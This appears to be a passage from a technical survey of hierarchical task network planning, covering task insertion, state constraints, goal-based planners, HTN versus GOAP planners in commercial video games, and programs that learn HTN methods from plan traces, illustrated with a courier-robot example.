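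These results assume that the planner may insert every action, because the argument fails if an action cut out with a loop isn't on the list of insertable actions. If that list is empty, the problem is ordinary HTN planning, which is undecidable when methods are partially ordered. An author who restricts insertion to protect the alarm therefore gives up the general guarantee of an answer. Totally ordered methods keep that guarantee. The author could replace insertion with a small task in every gap that becomes either nothing or one allowed action followed by the same task again. This is the earlier do-anything task with a shorter list of actions, and the methods stay totally ordered, so the problem stays decidable.

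### A planner with a list of insertable actions

Pantůčková and Barták, who knew of no earlier planner for task insertion as Geier and Bercher defined it, built one for totally ordered methods. They extended the definition so that the modeller chooses which actions the planner may insert. Their program alternates between two steps:

1. A parser generates a sequence of actions from the methods, ignoring every precondition. It uses the Earley algorithm, a standard way of parsing with a grammar, and produces shorter sequences first.
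2. A classical planner, Fast Downward, tries to make the sequence executable by adding actions from the list. If it fails, the parser produces another sequence.

To keep the classical planner from skipping or reordering the authored actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the program defines new facts $e_0, \dots, e_n$. Action $a_i$ needs $e_{i-1}$, deletes it and adds $e_i$, and the goal is $e_n$. The planner can reach that goal only by performing all the authored actions once each, in order.

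On the courier's problem with the guard away, the parser would start with the five-action badge sequence, since it is the shortest and the parser doesn't account for the missing badge. Fast Downward can add only the phone actions, so it can't supply a badge and the attempt fails. The parser then produces the seven-action register sequence, which Fast Downward completes by adding find-phone and page-guard. If Fast Downward could also add borrow-badge, the first attempt would succeed.

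The program also has a variant that goes through the authored actions in order and calls the classical planner to make a repair whenever a precondition doesn't hold. This can be faster on some problems, but it can also lead to a dead end, for instance if an early repair uses up a resource that a later step needs, so the variant may miss plans that exist. The plans it does find may be longer than necessary.

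No benchmarks for task insertion existed, so Pantůčková and Barták made two domains. For one, they removed route-finding from the methods of Transport, a delivery domain from the 2020 planning competition. The other, Pizza, has methods for recipes but none for collecting ingredients. Each run was limited to five minutes.

| | Transport | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 36 | 10 |
| Length of the shortest plans | 8 to 564 actions | 34 to 93 actions |
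| Plans from the on-the-fly variant | equally long | considerably longer |
| Faster variant | the optimal one | on the fly in half of the problems |

In Transport the inserted routes are independent of each other, so repairing them one at a time does not lengthen the plan, though the repeated calls to Fast Downward take time. In Pizza the optimal variant often collected several ingredients on one trip, while the other variant made a separate trip for each. But the optimal variant was much slower on the hardest problems. Many recipes were impossible with the ingredients at hand, and it had to call Fast Downward to find that out. On three of the ten problems it found a plan but ran out of time before proving that no shorter one existed.

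The experiments show that the approach works where authors leave out one kind of routine work. They give weaker evidence of its speed, because the researchers designed both domains to need insertion and compared only their own two variants. If no plan exists, the program may run forever, because recursive methods let the parser keep producing longer sequences.

The author would have few objections to the actions inserted in either domain, but one additional rule can change that. In the city that charges a toll for every stretch of road, a planner that may insert the drive action can add stretches that nobody pays for.

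### When a precondition has to hold

An author who wants nobody admitted during an alarm might add "alarm silent" as a precondition of the register method. In totally ordered planning, programs can replace such a precondition with a dummy action at the start of the method that checks the fact and changes nothing. This works when nothing can come between the check and the method's first real step. If the planner can insert actions, though, the robot can pass the check, sound the alarm and then sign the register. Pantůčková and Barták say this changes the precondition's meaning from "exactly before" to "sometime before". Their planner avoids the problem by attaching a method's preconditions to its first real action, here sign-register.

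The robot can still sign first and sound the alarm afterwards, because a precondition no longer applies once the method has begun. To prevent this, the author needs a condition that must hold throughout a stretch of the plan. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints* (Xiao, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) adds such conditions to task insertion. A constraint $(t, \varphi, t')$ requires $\varphi$ to be true in every state from the end of task $t$ to the start of task $t'$, whichever actions the planner inserts in between. If the courier's author requires the alarm to stay silent between go-to-hall and drop, the planner pages the guard even when it may insert any action.

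One example is a cleaning robot that must clean the floor and then the table, always keeping 10% of its battery in reserve. Cleaning the floor takes a full charge, so no plan satisfies the constraint. If the human author replaces this constraint with a battery check between the two jobs, the planner can insert a recharge just before the check. The robot then passes the check, although its battery was below 10% before the recharge.

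With these constraints, deciding whether a plan exists remains 2-NEXPTIME-complete for partially ordered methods with variables, because the planner can still ignore recursion. But the author again has to foresee what could go wrong. A rule about the alarm doesn't stop the robot from bringing the guard back by some other unpleasant means, whereas a short list of actions the planner may insert does.

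The 2017 definition also lets the planner insert steps between the formal start of a compound task and its first authored step, and between its last authored step and its formal end. In another of its examples, the method for travelling to the centre of Melbourne contains only the flight, but a constraint requires the traveller to be in the centre when the task ends. The planner can satisfy the constraint by inserting a taxi ride after the flight. Because the planner can also insert steps after the formal start, a condition at the start of a compound task again needs to hold only at some point before the first real step.

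### Restricting conditions instead of actions

An earlier proposal, *Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains* (Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava, 1998), lets domain authors decide, fact by fact, where the planner may add its own steps. It starts from a classical goal and gives compound tasks preconditions and effects, so that the planner can add them to a plan as it adds actions. It treats methods as the user's prescriptions for good plans, so a plan respects the user's intent only if it fits the compound tasks provided for its goals.

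In their travel domain, the compound task of travelling decomposes into a journey by bus or by train, each with a ticket. Hitchhiking is an action that belongs to no method. A planner that must get a traveller to San Francisco has six options, including travelling, going by bus, hitchhiking and simply getting out of a bus there. To respect the user's intent, it must pick the most abstract option available. Getting out of a bus is part of going by bus, which is part of travelling, so the planner adds "travel" and decomposes it into a journey with a ticket.

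That rule doesn't determine whether the planner may hitchhike, because no compound task contains hitchhiking. The author decides this by declaring whether the methods cover every desirable way of making a particular fact true. If the author declares that they cover every desirable way of getting to a place, the planner may not hitchhike. Otherwise it may, though Kambhampati and colleagues would have it try the methods first.

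The courier's author could make this declaration for "robot in lab". The planner would then have to use be-admitted, which rules out using the guard's card, slipping in behind a member of staff, and any way into the lab that someone adds to the model later. The planner could still sound the alarm, because the declaration doesn't cover "guard at desk". To prevent that, the author would need a second declaration and a method for fetching the guard by phone. The declarations restrict only the steps that a planner adds to make the fact true. If an action is in the plan for some other reason, the planner may use its effect.

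Geier and Bercher criticise this framework because it has no initial task network. They argue that the planner never has to use a compound task, so compound tasks only speed up the search for classical plans. That is right for facts without a declaration. If the author has made a declaration for a fact, the planner can't add an action of its own to achieve it, and the methods do restrict how the planner achieves it.

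Kambhampati and colleagues also separate two kinds of completeness. A planner is complete if it can return every plan the methods allow. The methods are complete if they cover every plan people would want, and no algorithm can guarantee this second kind. The researchers call checking it "quite tedious" and were surprised to find so little discussion of it in the literature on HTN applications.

### Methods as suggestions

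GoDeL goes furthest towards free planning. *The GoDeL Planning System* (Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, 2013) attaches methods to goals instead of tasks, and each method lists subgoals to achieve on the way to a goal. Any executable sequence of actions that achieves the goals in order counts as a solution, whether or not it follows the methods, which only guide the search.

GoDeL works on one goal at a time. It first tries the methods and actions that could contribute to the goal. If those fail, it looks for landmarks (facts that every plan must make true) and makes subgoals of those that some method can help achieve. If that fails too, it chains actions together without guidance. Landmarks let it use a method for a small job as part of a larger one. For example, a method for moving packages within a city doesn't apply to a delivery between cities, but GoDeL can infer that the package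 must pass through both airports and use the method for the trips at either end.

The researchers tested GoDeL with a complete set of methods, a moderate set and a small one. The table shows what share of each plan came from unguided chaining.

| Domain | Complete methods | Moderate | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Blocks World | 9% | 48% | 59% |
| Depots | 8% | 59% | 75% |

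In Logistics, removing the method for deliveries between cities made almost no difference, because GoDeL inferred the missing subgoals. With only the method for deliveries within a city, planning took nearly ten times as long and plans were almost twice as long. An author can therefore start with a few methods and add more where the planner performs poorly, without making any solvable problem unsolvable.

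Shivashankar and colleagues prove that GoDeL finds a plan whenever a classical one exists, and this guarantee removes the author's control over the means. Suppose the courier has no alarm, phone or spare badge, the guard is away, and the only way into the lab is with the guard's card. GoDeL must eventually return a plan that includes taking the card, whatever methods the author has written. An ordinary HTN planner would report failure and leave a person to decide.

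Another planner, Duet, keeps the two approaches separate. According to Shivashankar and colleagues, it combines SHOP2 with the classical planner LPG, and authors mark which planner handles each task. An author could reserve the admission procedure for SHOP2 and let LPG plan the rest.

### Turning insertions into methods

An inserted step may be a sign that a method is incomplete. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (Xiao, Wan and colleagues, 2019) uses the steps a planner had to insert to propose better methods. In its example, a package travels between two cities by truck, plane and truck again. The method for the air leg loads the package, flies it and unloads it, which fails if the plane is at another airport. A planner that can insert steps first flies the plane to the package. The system then adds that flight to the method, keeping all the original steps, and replaces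 the particular plane and airport with variables so that the method works for other planes and airports too. For any problem that can be solved only with insertion, some refinement of this kind makes it solvable without insertion.

The system also has to work out which method lacked the step. The extra flight could belong to the method for the air leg or the one for the whole shipment, and adding it to either would produce the same plan. Xiao and colleagues ask experts to rank the methods by how likely they are to be incomplete, and their system uses the ranking to choose among possible refinements. In experiments on three planning domains, they found the refined methods more effective on new problems than those from HTN-MAKER, a program that learns methods from examples.

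In the courier example, this procedure would make an emergency measure routine. If the planner once had the robot sound the alarm just before signing the register, the procedure could make the alarm the first step of the register method or a step in deliver, between go-to-hall and be-admitted. With the second choice, the library would gain a delivery method in which even a robot with a working badge sounds the alarm before swiping in.

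## How did hierarchical and goal-oriented planners compare in video games?

Game studios have used both HTN planners and classical planners in released games to control non-player characters (NPCs), the soldiers, animals and townspeople that no human plays. Games are a useful test of authored methods because an NPC exists to entertain the player, so its developers care how it fights as well as whether it wins.

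Verweij (2007), in *A hierarchically-layered multiplayer bot system for a first-person shooter*, describes these demands from inside Guerrilla, the Dutch studio then developing *Killzone 2*. Players should be able to recognise a character's strategy and work out an answer to it, so studios tend to avoid techniques such as machine learning that make characters hard to predict. Verweij gives the example of a friendly character who has to tell the player the final enemy's weakness. If the character had learned from earlier games that someone shoots it soon after it reveals the weakness, it would keep quiet, and the player could never win. Another character might sensibly decide to open a door and fire into the room behind it, but the player should open that door, because starting the fight gives the player a sense of control. The people who script the story therefore want to be able to give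 characters orders that override their own choices.

### How GOAP plans

Goal-oriented action planning (GOAP) is a simplified form of classical planning that Monolith Productions introduced in the shooter *F.E.A.R.* (2005). *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games*, by GOAP's designer Jeff Orkin, explains it through problems in an earlier Monolith game, *No One Lives Forever 2*. Characters in that game typically had about 25 goals, such as Patrol or Chase, and each goal contained a hard-coded sequence of steps. A GOAP goal contains only a condition, and the planner works out the steps during play.

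The search starts from the goal and works backwards. For a character who wants an enemy dead, it goes like this:

| Condition to satisfy | Action that achieves it | What that action requires |
|---|---|---|
| target is dead | Attack | weapon is loaded |
| weapon is loaded | LoadWeapon | weapon is drawn |
| weapon is drawn | DrawWeapon | nothing |

The character then performs the actions in the opposite order. The planner decides which partial plan to extend next using A*, which many games also use to find routes across a map. A* ranks each partial plan by $f = g + h$, where $g$ is the total cost of the actions chosen so far and $h$ is the number of conditions still unsatisfied.

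If the character has no weapon, DrawWeapon can't run and the planner searches for an alternative. In Orkin's example it finds a mounted laser. If the laser has no power, the plan begins with a trip to the generator. Nobody wrote that sequence, and Orkin lists handling such unforeseen dependencies as one of GOAP's main benefits, along with less repetitive, less predictable behaviour.

Developers can still shape what a GOAP character does. They can give each type of character its own actions, so that a human opens a door and a cyborg smashes it off its hinges. They can also add preconditions. Orkin's team once wanted characters to turn on the lights before entering a dark room, and had to revisit the code of every goal. In GOAP, one precondition on the movement action covers every plan that involves walking into a room. An HTN author whose methods list the steps explicitly would have to find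 every method that needs the new step.

Orkin also describes "context preconditions", which the planner checks but never tries to make true. For instance, Attack might require the target to be in view. They would also help the courier's author. If "robot has badge" were a context precondition of the badge method, a planner allowed to insert steps couldn't satisfy it by borrowing the badge in the desk drawer.

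### Ordered branches at Guerrilla

*Killzone 2* (2009) was the first commercial game built on HTN planning, according to *Social Impact*, a textbook section on AI in practice. Soldiers in the first *Killzone* followed fixed sequences of actions that a priority mechanism chose among. The HTN planner instead assembled sequences based on each soldier's situation. Guerrilla's developers therefore saw HTN planning as giving characters more freedom, whereas a studio coming from GOAP would have seen it as a restriction.

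Guerrilla explains the planner of *Horizon Zero Dawn* with a toy task, "eat fruit". The method has three branches, which the planner tries in order: eat something the character is carrying, get something from home, or buy something in a store. For the first branch, a solver looks for an item the character has that is both edible and a fruit. It may try a wallet and a sandwich before finding a banana. The planner then breaks the task into taking the banana, preparing it and eating it. Preparing is itself a compound task, which means peeling for a banana and unwrapping for a sandwich.

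With this order, a character who has fruit at home never goes to the store, however far away home is. A GOAP designer would express the same preference through costs. The planner adds up the costs of whole plans, so a character with a long walk home might go to the store instead. That may well be more sensible, but the designer has to work out the totals to know when it will happen.

### Why did High Moon change planners?

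High Moon Studios used an HTN planner in *Fall of Cybertron*, a *Transformers* shooter that followed its *War for Cybertron*. The evidence that the studio had used GOAP before is weaker. Episode Calendar lists a video by the channel AI and Games about how High Moon adopted GOAP in the series, with HTN planning as the alternative.

High Moon's public statements don't make clear why it switched planners. Game Informer's *The Enemies & AI Of Transformers* (2011) reports that the studio felt it had to rethink its enemies, although the AI of *War for Cybertron* was "completely functional". The article stresses how much a player takes in within seconds, including what the enemies are doing, which weapons are at hand and where the cover is. Those are reasons to redesign the enemies with either kind of planner. The studio's Troy Humphreys later wrote a chapter on HTN planning, and its abstract presents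 HTN as one of many ways to select behaviour, alongside state machines and neural networks.

He has also reported that the HTN planner was the fastest AI component in *Fall of Cybertron*. This is consistent with a switch made for speed, but it compares the planner with the rest of the game's AI, not with an earlier GOAP planner. High Moon may have wanted tighter control over its characters, but none of these statements confirms that.

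### Logs from three shooters

In *Game AI Planning Analytics*, Jacopin (2014) compared the planners of three released games by recording every plan they produced during play. He modified *F.E.A.R.*, whose code was partly public, and played it himself. Developers of the other two games played them and sent him the logs. The rates and averages in this table are calculated from his counts.

| | *F.E.A.R.* (2005) | *Killzone 3* (2011) | *Fall of Cybertron* (2012) |
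|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | GOAP | HTN | HTN |
| Player | Jacopin | Arjen Beij of Guerrilla | Troy Humphreys of High Moon |
| Playing time | about 3 h 45 min | 13 min | 35 min 30 s |
| Plans | 6,679 | 2,349 | 8,751 |
| Plans per minute | 30 | 180 | 247 |
| Distinct actions in the logs | 55 | 44 | 137 |
| Of these, for fighting | 27 | 11 | 30 |
| Average actions per plan | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Jacopin concludes that GOAP plans are short, with one or two actions, while HTN plans usually have two to five. He suggests that an HTN planner can add several actions at once, whereas GOAP has to search for each one. The difference may be smaller than it looks. The most common action in *Killzone 3* is RememberActivePlan, a piece of bookkeeping that appears 2,355 times in 2,349 plans. Without it, the average falls to 1.7 actions, close to the figure for *F.E.A.R.*

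Jacopin also measured "planning speed", meaning the number of plans per second for each character, not the computing time per plan. The median roughly doubled from *F.E.A.R.* to *Killzone 3* and again to *Fall of Cybertron*. He reads this as progress, but a high rate can also mean that plans keep failing or that the game replans more often than necessary. The logs can't distinguish these cases because they don't record the character's goal or situation. In *F.E.A.R.*, the planner produced 393 plans for one rat, continuing long after the player had left its tunnel.

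The logs are more informative about repetition. In *F.E.A.R.*, the most repeated plan, walking to a spot and using an object there, makes up 2,355 of the 6,679 plans, or 35%. (The match with the bookkeeping count in *Killzone 3* appears to be a coincidence.) The most repeated plan in *Fall of Cybertron*, choosing a new attack point and flying to it, makes up 21%, and the most repeated one in *Killzone 3* makes up 5%. So the largest share belongs to the planner without authored sequences. Jacopin asks whether games should store such plans in a table and look them up instead of searching each time.

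He also found that action costs had no clear influence on how often characters in *F.E.A.R.* used an action. That is a weak test of whether costs can control behavior, because costs only matter when more than one plan would work, and how often characters use an action also depends on how often a suitable situation arises.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the planner, because the three games also differ in their levels, enemies and engines, and seven years separate the first from the last. Two of the three players worked for the studios whose games they were recording. The 44 actions of *Killzone 3* come from 13 minutes in one level, and a longer session might have added others. Style of play also affected the results. Jacopin found that he had to stop rushing into rooms and killing everyone at once, because doing so gave the planner no chance to produce a meaningful plan.

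### The same game with different planners

Building several planners for one game removes most of these differences. Cartier did this in a Montreal master's thesis, *Étude comparative de planificateurs appliqués au domaine des jeux vidéo* (2011). He programmed a simple shooter on a 30-by-30 grid with doors, grenades, movable obstacles and coins. To control its characters, he wrote a GOAP planner, an HTN planner and a state machine, which is a set of behaviours with hand-written rules for switching between them. He matched the controllers against each other on random maps, and each pair played every map twice, swapping starting positions.

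In about 30,000 games of Cartier's contest, a character that took long to decide stood still while its opponent acted. In another 75,000, neither side could move until both had decided.

| | State machine | GOAP | HTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won when thinking time counts | 49.9% | 51.4% | 48.5% |
| Games won when it doesn't | 36.3% | 57.1% | 56.0% |
| Average thinking time | 6.3 ms | 3.9 ms | 4.3 ms |
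| Longest thinking time in a game, on average | 89 ms | 226 ms | 327 ms |
| Actions per plan | – | 2.9 | 2.1 |

(The last three rows come from the games in which thinking time counted.)

GOAP beat HTN in their direct matches, by 8,094 games to 7,510 when thinking time counted and by 20,037 to 19,619 when it didn't. These counts come from subtracting each planner's wins against the state machine from its total wins. The first margin is too wide to be luck, and Cartier attributes the HTN planner's weaker results to its longer pauses. The second is so narrow that luck could explain it. Cartier's significance tests don't settle whether it does, because they check only whether each average and variance differs from zero.

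The near tie is unsurprising because he built the HTN agent by translating the GOAP agent. Every GOAP action became an HTN method or action. The HTN planner listed all the plans it could generate and chose the lowest-cost one, so the order of methods did not encode a preference. The experiment therefore compares two ways of searching through much the same knowledge, and it gives little evidence about what happens when an HTN author uses methods to exclude plans.

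GOAP's plans were longer than the HTN planner's in Cartier's comparison, the reverse of Jacopin's finding. When Cartier broke the plans into single moves, such as stepping to the next square, the two were about equally long (9.6 and 9.9 moves). Plan length depends heavily on how much the programmer includes in each action.

### Which was easier to write?

Cartier found GOAP the hardest of the three to build, partly because its backward search plans late actions first. In one of his examples, the agent's goal is to get a coin, but a heavy obstacle blocks the way. The agent needs a strength bonus to move the obstacle, and the nearest bonus is behind it. The search has already marked the obstacle as moved when it looks for the bonus, so it returns a plan in which the agent walks through the obstacle to collect the bonus.

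Optional steps were also difficult to handle in GOAP. Cartier wanted agents to blind an opponent with a flash grenade before they fired. Shooting doesn't require a blinded target, so GOAP never included the grenade, just as a classical planner never has the courier sign the register. He had to add a second shooting action that works only on a blinded enemy and give it a cost of 2, compared with 6 for the ordinary shot. Adjusting the costs took several rounds, because a value that produced the right behaviour in one situation could produce the wrong behaviour in another.

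Costs also gave imprecise control over plans because Cartier adopted Orkin's estimate of the remaining work, which counts unsatisfied conditions. Throwing the flash grenade costs 1 but satisfies two conditions, since the enemy becomes both blind and slow. The estimate can therefore exceed the true cost, and the search may not return the lowest-cost plan. Cartier accepted this because it made the agent's behavior more varied and its decisions faster.

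He found the HTN agent much simpler to write, because the representation was intuitive and he could predict its plans by breaking down the hierarchy. That also made its costs easier to set. The rules of the game changed substantially halfway through the project, and the HTN agent handled the change best. He had to rebuild almost the whole state machine, while the planners needed only some new, changed or deleted actions.

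Two years later, Černý and Gemrot, in *HTN or State Space*, reported the opposite experience with one of their two games. They compared the HTN planner JSHOP2 with two general-purpose classical planners, SGPlan 6 and Metric-FF, but did not test GOAP. In their first game, modelled on the 1984 title *Spy vs. Spy*, two agents race to collect items from rooms full of traps, and the game keeps running while a planner computes its plan. Over 810 runs, SGPlan beat JSHOP2 in 86% of their matches, and JSHOP2 beat Metric-FF in 87% of theirs. Because JSHOP2 finished between the two classical planners, the quality of the particular program mattered at least as much as the kind of planning.

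The actions of this game were straightforward to describe for the classical planners. The first set of methods for JSHOP2 performed far worse than either classical planner. To make JSHOP2 competitive, the researchers had to add rules for which items to try first and call a separate route-finding program.

Their second game pits two pairs of soldiers against each other among pieces of cover. Over 720 runs, no planner was significantly better than another at the same level of detail, but planners that assigned roles to the soldiers beat planners that chose every move, winning between 69% and 79% of the matches. JSHOP2 took under 10 milliseconds per plan and the classical planners slightly more than 100, but the shortest turn lasted 100 milliseconds, so JSHOP2's speed brought no significant advantage. Part of the classical planners' time may have gone into starting a separate program for each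 plan. The role-based version took about the same effort to write for JSHOP2 and the classical planners.

These experiences are easier to reconcile than they seem. Cartier already had his GOAP actions and costs when he translated them into a hierarchy, so some of the design work was done. In the spy game, a good order of actions depends on where the items and traps are, so an author can't write it in advance. In both studies, though, the programmers judged the effort by their own impressions. Nobody timed the work or gave it to other people, which Černý and Gemrot name as the next step.

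### Planning before the game runs

In *Offline Planning with Hierarchical Task Networks in Video Games*, Kelly, Botea and Koenig planned in advance so that the game did not have to plan during play. They used JSHOP2 to plan a day's activities for townspeople in the role-playing game *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, then converted the plans into the game's existing script format. The library had 12 compound tasks, 19 actions and 40 methods in 180 lines of code.

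The planner schedules all the characters together because they depend on each other. In the paper's example, Bob wakes up, walks to Fred's food shop and waits for it to open. Fred arrives before Bob gives up, so Bob buys food and eats. He then goes to the forest, skins a deer and sells the skin at Stan's shop. The methods for getting food include hunting, shopping and two indirect ones, learning to hunt and earning money. If nothing sensible applies for an hour, the planner picks a random action so that the character doesn't stand idle.

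Planning 24 hours for 3 characters took 6 seconds, and planning for 40 took 29 seconds and produced a joint plan of 3,566 steps. Each of the 40 scripts ran to up to 500 lines, which the researchers reasonably call extremely tedious to write by hand. They also say that the characters behaved more realistically, with more varied routines. For example, a tired shopkeeper can close early, and the planner rearranges the other characters' errands around it. This is the researchers' own observation of the system they built, and they did not support it with a comparison by players or a count of how much the routines varied.

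Offline planning gives developers the most control of any approach here, since they can read or play through every script before they release the game. But a script can fail when the player interferes. For example, if the player kills Fred, Bob's script fails. The researchers propose rules that stop players from killing characters required by a plan.

### Surprise and control in practice

The claim that GOAP characters surprise people rests mainly on Orkin's testimony. In his laser and generator example, the planner finds a sequence that nobody wrote, but the repeated plans in the *F.E.A.R.* logs show that it often finds the same one. Surprise may still depend on a few rare plans, which a count of common ones would miss. Cartier measured variety by how evenly an agent spread its movements over the squares it visited. On a scale from 0 to 1, GOAP scored 0.922, HTN 0.919 and the state machine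 between 0.918 and 0.919. His HTN agent was a copy of the GOAP one, so these scores are weak evidence about methods designed to be restrictive.

The belief that HTN planning gives designers more control is better supported, because by definition an HTN plan can contain only what the methods allow. The evidence that designers feel more in control, or predict their characters better, comes from personal reports. Cartier says he could foresee HTN plans more easily, but he was judging his own code. None of these studies asked designers to predict what a character would do, or asked players afterwards whether the character's behavior made sense.

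Studios have kept using both kinds of planner. Game Developer's *Postmortem* on *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* and *Immortals Fenyx Rising* describes a team that chose GOAP partly for production reasons and partly so that characters would make more use of their surroundings, such as by picking up nearby objects as weapons. That is close to Orkin's original argument. The abstract for GDC Vault's *Goal-Oriented Action Planning*, a lecture by several studios, describes GOAP as having had "its ups and downs" in its first ten years.

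Complaints about HTN planning are more about slow reactions than about control. Namiki, Mori and colleagues (2021), from the publisher Square Enix, call it widespread in the industry but say that it doesn't work effectively in more recent, faster games, and they identify replanning as the fundamental problem. Cartier had noticed something similar with both of his planners, when an agent that planned to stab its opponent walked to where the opponent had been standing, found nobody there and planned again. *A Hybrid Approach to Planning and Execution in Dynamic Environments*, by Neufeld, Mostaghim and Brand, combines the two common remedies. An HTN planner sets the character's long-term strategy, and behaviour trees, which are trees of checks and actions that the game evaluates repeatedly, handle its immediate reactions, so both levels have a structure written by people.

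The latest of these studio accounts is from 2024, so it is unclear from them what developers have preferred since. In *HTN Planning in Decima*, Verweij (2024) described how HTN planning still drives the high-level decisions of Guerrilla's characters, seventeen years after his thesis. His talk covered a diagram for following the planner as it backtracks, and how Guerrilla's programmers debug decompositions while the game is running. Even with that much experience of writing methods, Guerrilla's developers need to watch the planner run to find out why a character did what it did.

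## Can the methods be learned instead of written?

Programs can learn HTN methods from solved problems, and the learned methods often solve new problems too. That could spare authors much of their work. But Langley reviews two decades of this research in *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning* and finds that learning hasn't yet replaced writing methods by hand. Learning also tends to weaken the author's control, because many learning programs look only for steps that produce a task's result, whereas an author writes a method to settle how a robot should do the task.

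### What a learner receives and what it has to find

A learner usually starts with the facts that can describe a state, the actions, and a set of plan traces. According to Langley, the traces can come from a planner that solved small problems by searching, or from a person who knows the work. The person may also group the steps of each trace into tasks, which takes extra effort.

Langley divides the learner's job into three parts. For the courier, the learner first has to group sign-register, ask-guard, wait-for-guard and enter-open-door together. It then has to identify these four steps and the pair swipe-badge and enter-open-door as two ways of doing the same task, be-admitted. Finally, it has to find each method's preconditions, such as having a badge for the badge method. Langley considers this last part the hardest and the weakest point of existing learners. A program that analyses a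 single trace can produce needlessly specific conditions, and one that compares many traces needs more data.

The earliest programs of this kind were given the methods and learned only their preconditions. *Learning to do HTN planning* (Ilghami, Nau and Munoz-Avila, 2006) describes HDL, a program that starts with no information about the methods and learns them from the traces of an expert problem-solver. In most of the experiments, HDL converged fully with about 200 traces or fewer.

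### From one delivery to five methods

The learner HTN-MAKER (Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter, 2008) needs a list of tasks from the author along with the traces. For each task, the author declares preconditions and effects, which define what it means to accomplish the task but not how to accomplish it.

Hogg (2007), in *From Task Definitions and Plan Traces to HTN Methods*, works through a delivery by truck and plane. A package starts in a truck at airport 1, where a plane is waiting, and has to reach airport 2. The plan trace has four actions: unload-truck, load-plane, fly-plane and unload-plane. The only task is deliver, and its declared effect is that the package is at the destination.

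HTN-MAKER steps through the trace and looks for states in which the declared effect holds for some place. The first one comes right after unload-truck, because the package is then at airport 1. The program concludes that unloading a truck is a way to deliver a package to wherever the truck is. The effect holds again after unload-plane, this time for airport 2, and from there the program works backwards. It keeps a set $g$ of facts that still have to come from somewhere. If an action $a$ supplies at least one of them, the facts needed before that action are

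$$R(g,a) = (g \setminus add(a)) \cup pre(a)$$

If the action supplies none of the facts in $g$, $g$ stays the same and the program leaves the action out of the method. Here $g$ starts as "package at airport 2". Unload-plane supplies that fact and needs the package in the plane and the plane at airport 2. Fly-plane brings the plane to airport 2 and needs it to start at airport 1. Load-plane puts the package in the plane and needs both at airport 1.

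The program learns a method at each step back, and each longer method reuses a shorter one:

| Where the package is | Subtasks of deliver |
|---|---|
| in a truck at the destination | unload-truck |
| in a plane at the destination | unload-plane |
| in a plane at another airport | fly-plane to the destination, deliver |
| at another airport where a plane is waiting | load-plane, deliver |
| in a truck at another airport where a plane is waiting | deliver to this airport, deliver to the destination |

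The program also replaces the names in the trace with variables, so that the methods work for other packages, vehicles and airports. Hogg's (2011) dissertation on the same program, *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks*, compares two ways of doing this. Suppose the truck in a trace started at the package's destination. Strong generalisation keeps this coincidence, so the learned method applies only when a truck starts at the destination. Weak generalisation lets the truck start anywhere, which is better here because its starting place makes no difference.

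### How much do the learned methods cover?

Hogg tested HTN-MAKER in five domains. For each, he generated 400 small problems, used 300 for learning and 100 for testing, and repeated this five times with different selections. In Blocks World, a domain about stacking blocks, the methods learned from one trace solved more than 40% of the test problems on average, and five traces were enough for 80%. In Zeno, an air-travel domain, four traces were enough for 90%. In Logistics, a delivery domain with trucks and planes, HTN-MAKER covered every test problem after at most 62 traces when it used weak generalisation. It learned most slowly in Rovers, where robots navigate Mars.

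The number of methods depended heavily on whether the program removed those that a more general method made unnecessary. The table gives averages after 300 traces with weak generalisation.

| Domain | Methods with pruning | Methods without pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 146 | 1,001 |
| Logistics | 42 | 230 |
| Zeno | 11 | 4,212 |
| Satellites | 20 | 66 |
| Rovers | 152 | 764 |

Pruning rarely affected how many problems the methods could solve. The exception was the satellite domain, where the pruned set did clearly worse from about the tenth trace on, and one later trace reduced the number of problems it could solve.

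Learned methods can also fail to achieve their task's intended effects. In Hogg's example, a method builds a pile of three blocks by putting B on C and then calling a task that puts A on B. A learned method for that second task starts by lifting B off C, which destroys the bottom of the pile. Hogg's remedy is to end every method with a check that the task's effects hold. He used this check throughout the experiments, and his logs contain no case where it was needed.

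These are good results for a program that has to find any solution quickly. But Hogg generated the traces with the automatic planner FF instead of collecting them from people, so the learned methods reflect how a classical planner solves problems.

### What would HTN-MAKER learn from the courier?

If a classical planner supplied the courier's traces, the shortest would be the five-action plan that uses the guard's card. HTN-MAKER would turn that plan into methods, and taking the card would become a permitted step.

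A careful demonstration doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an employee steers the robot through the approved seven actions, and the declared effect of deliver is "parcel in lab". HTN-MAKER works back from the end. Drop puts the parcel in the lab, enter-open-door gets the robot in, wait-for-guard opens the door, and ask-guard tells the guard about the request. Sign-register supplies only the fact "robot's name in register", which no later step needs, so HTN-MAKER leaves the action out of the method, however many times the employee demonstrates it. Hogg designed the program to skip such actions because a long trace contains many that have nothing to do with the task it is analysing.

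The learned methods also make the guard optional. HTN-MAKER learns a method at every step back through the plan, and one of these applies when the robot is in the hall with the parcel and the door is open. That method's first step is to walk in. Nothing in the courier's model closes the door after a delivery, so from the second delivery on the robot can enter without asking anyone, whereas the hand-written register method makes it ask every time.

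The author can restore the signature by adding "robot's name in register" to the declared effects of deliver. The program then keeps sign-register because it supplies a fact that the task needs. But the name stays in the register after the first delivery, so the learned methods let the robot skip the signature on later ones. Like a classical goal, declared effects specify a result, not the actions the robot must take to reach it.

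In the theory behind HTN-MAKER, this is a strength. Hogg calls a learner sound if every plan its methods produce for a task also solves the matching classical problem, whatever means the plan uses. He also proves that HTN-MAKER can learn, from a finite number of examples, methods that solve every solvable problem the declared tasks can express. With such a guarantee, as with GoDeL, the planner that treats methods only as guidance, the card will be used if there is no other way into the lab. Experiments that measure coverage likewise count an unsolved problem against the learner, even where the author would want the planner to fail.

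Some learners would keep the signature. Langley describes programs that look for recurring sequences across many traces, much as a linguist might infer a grammar from sentences. If every trace contains the signature, nothing would lead such a program to leave it out. The program also could not tell a rule from a habit, so if the employees who recorded the traces always walked in behind a colleague, the learned procedure would include that too.

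In either case, the traces show what someone did but not what the lab allows, so a learner can't tell when an action was an exception. Replacing names with variables widens the exception further. If the guard once lent the robot the card from the desk, the learned method may cover any card on any desk.

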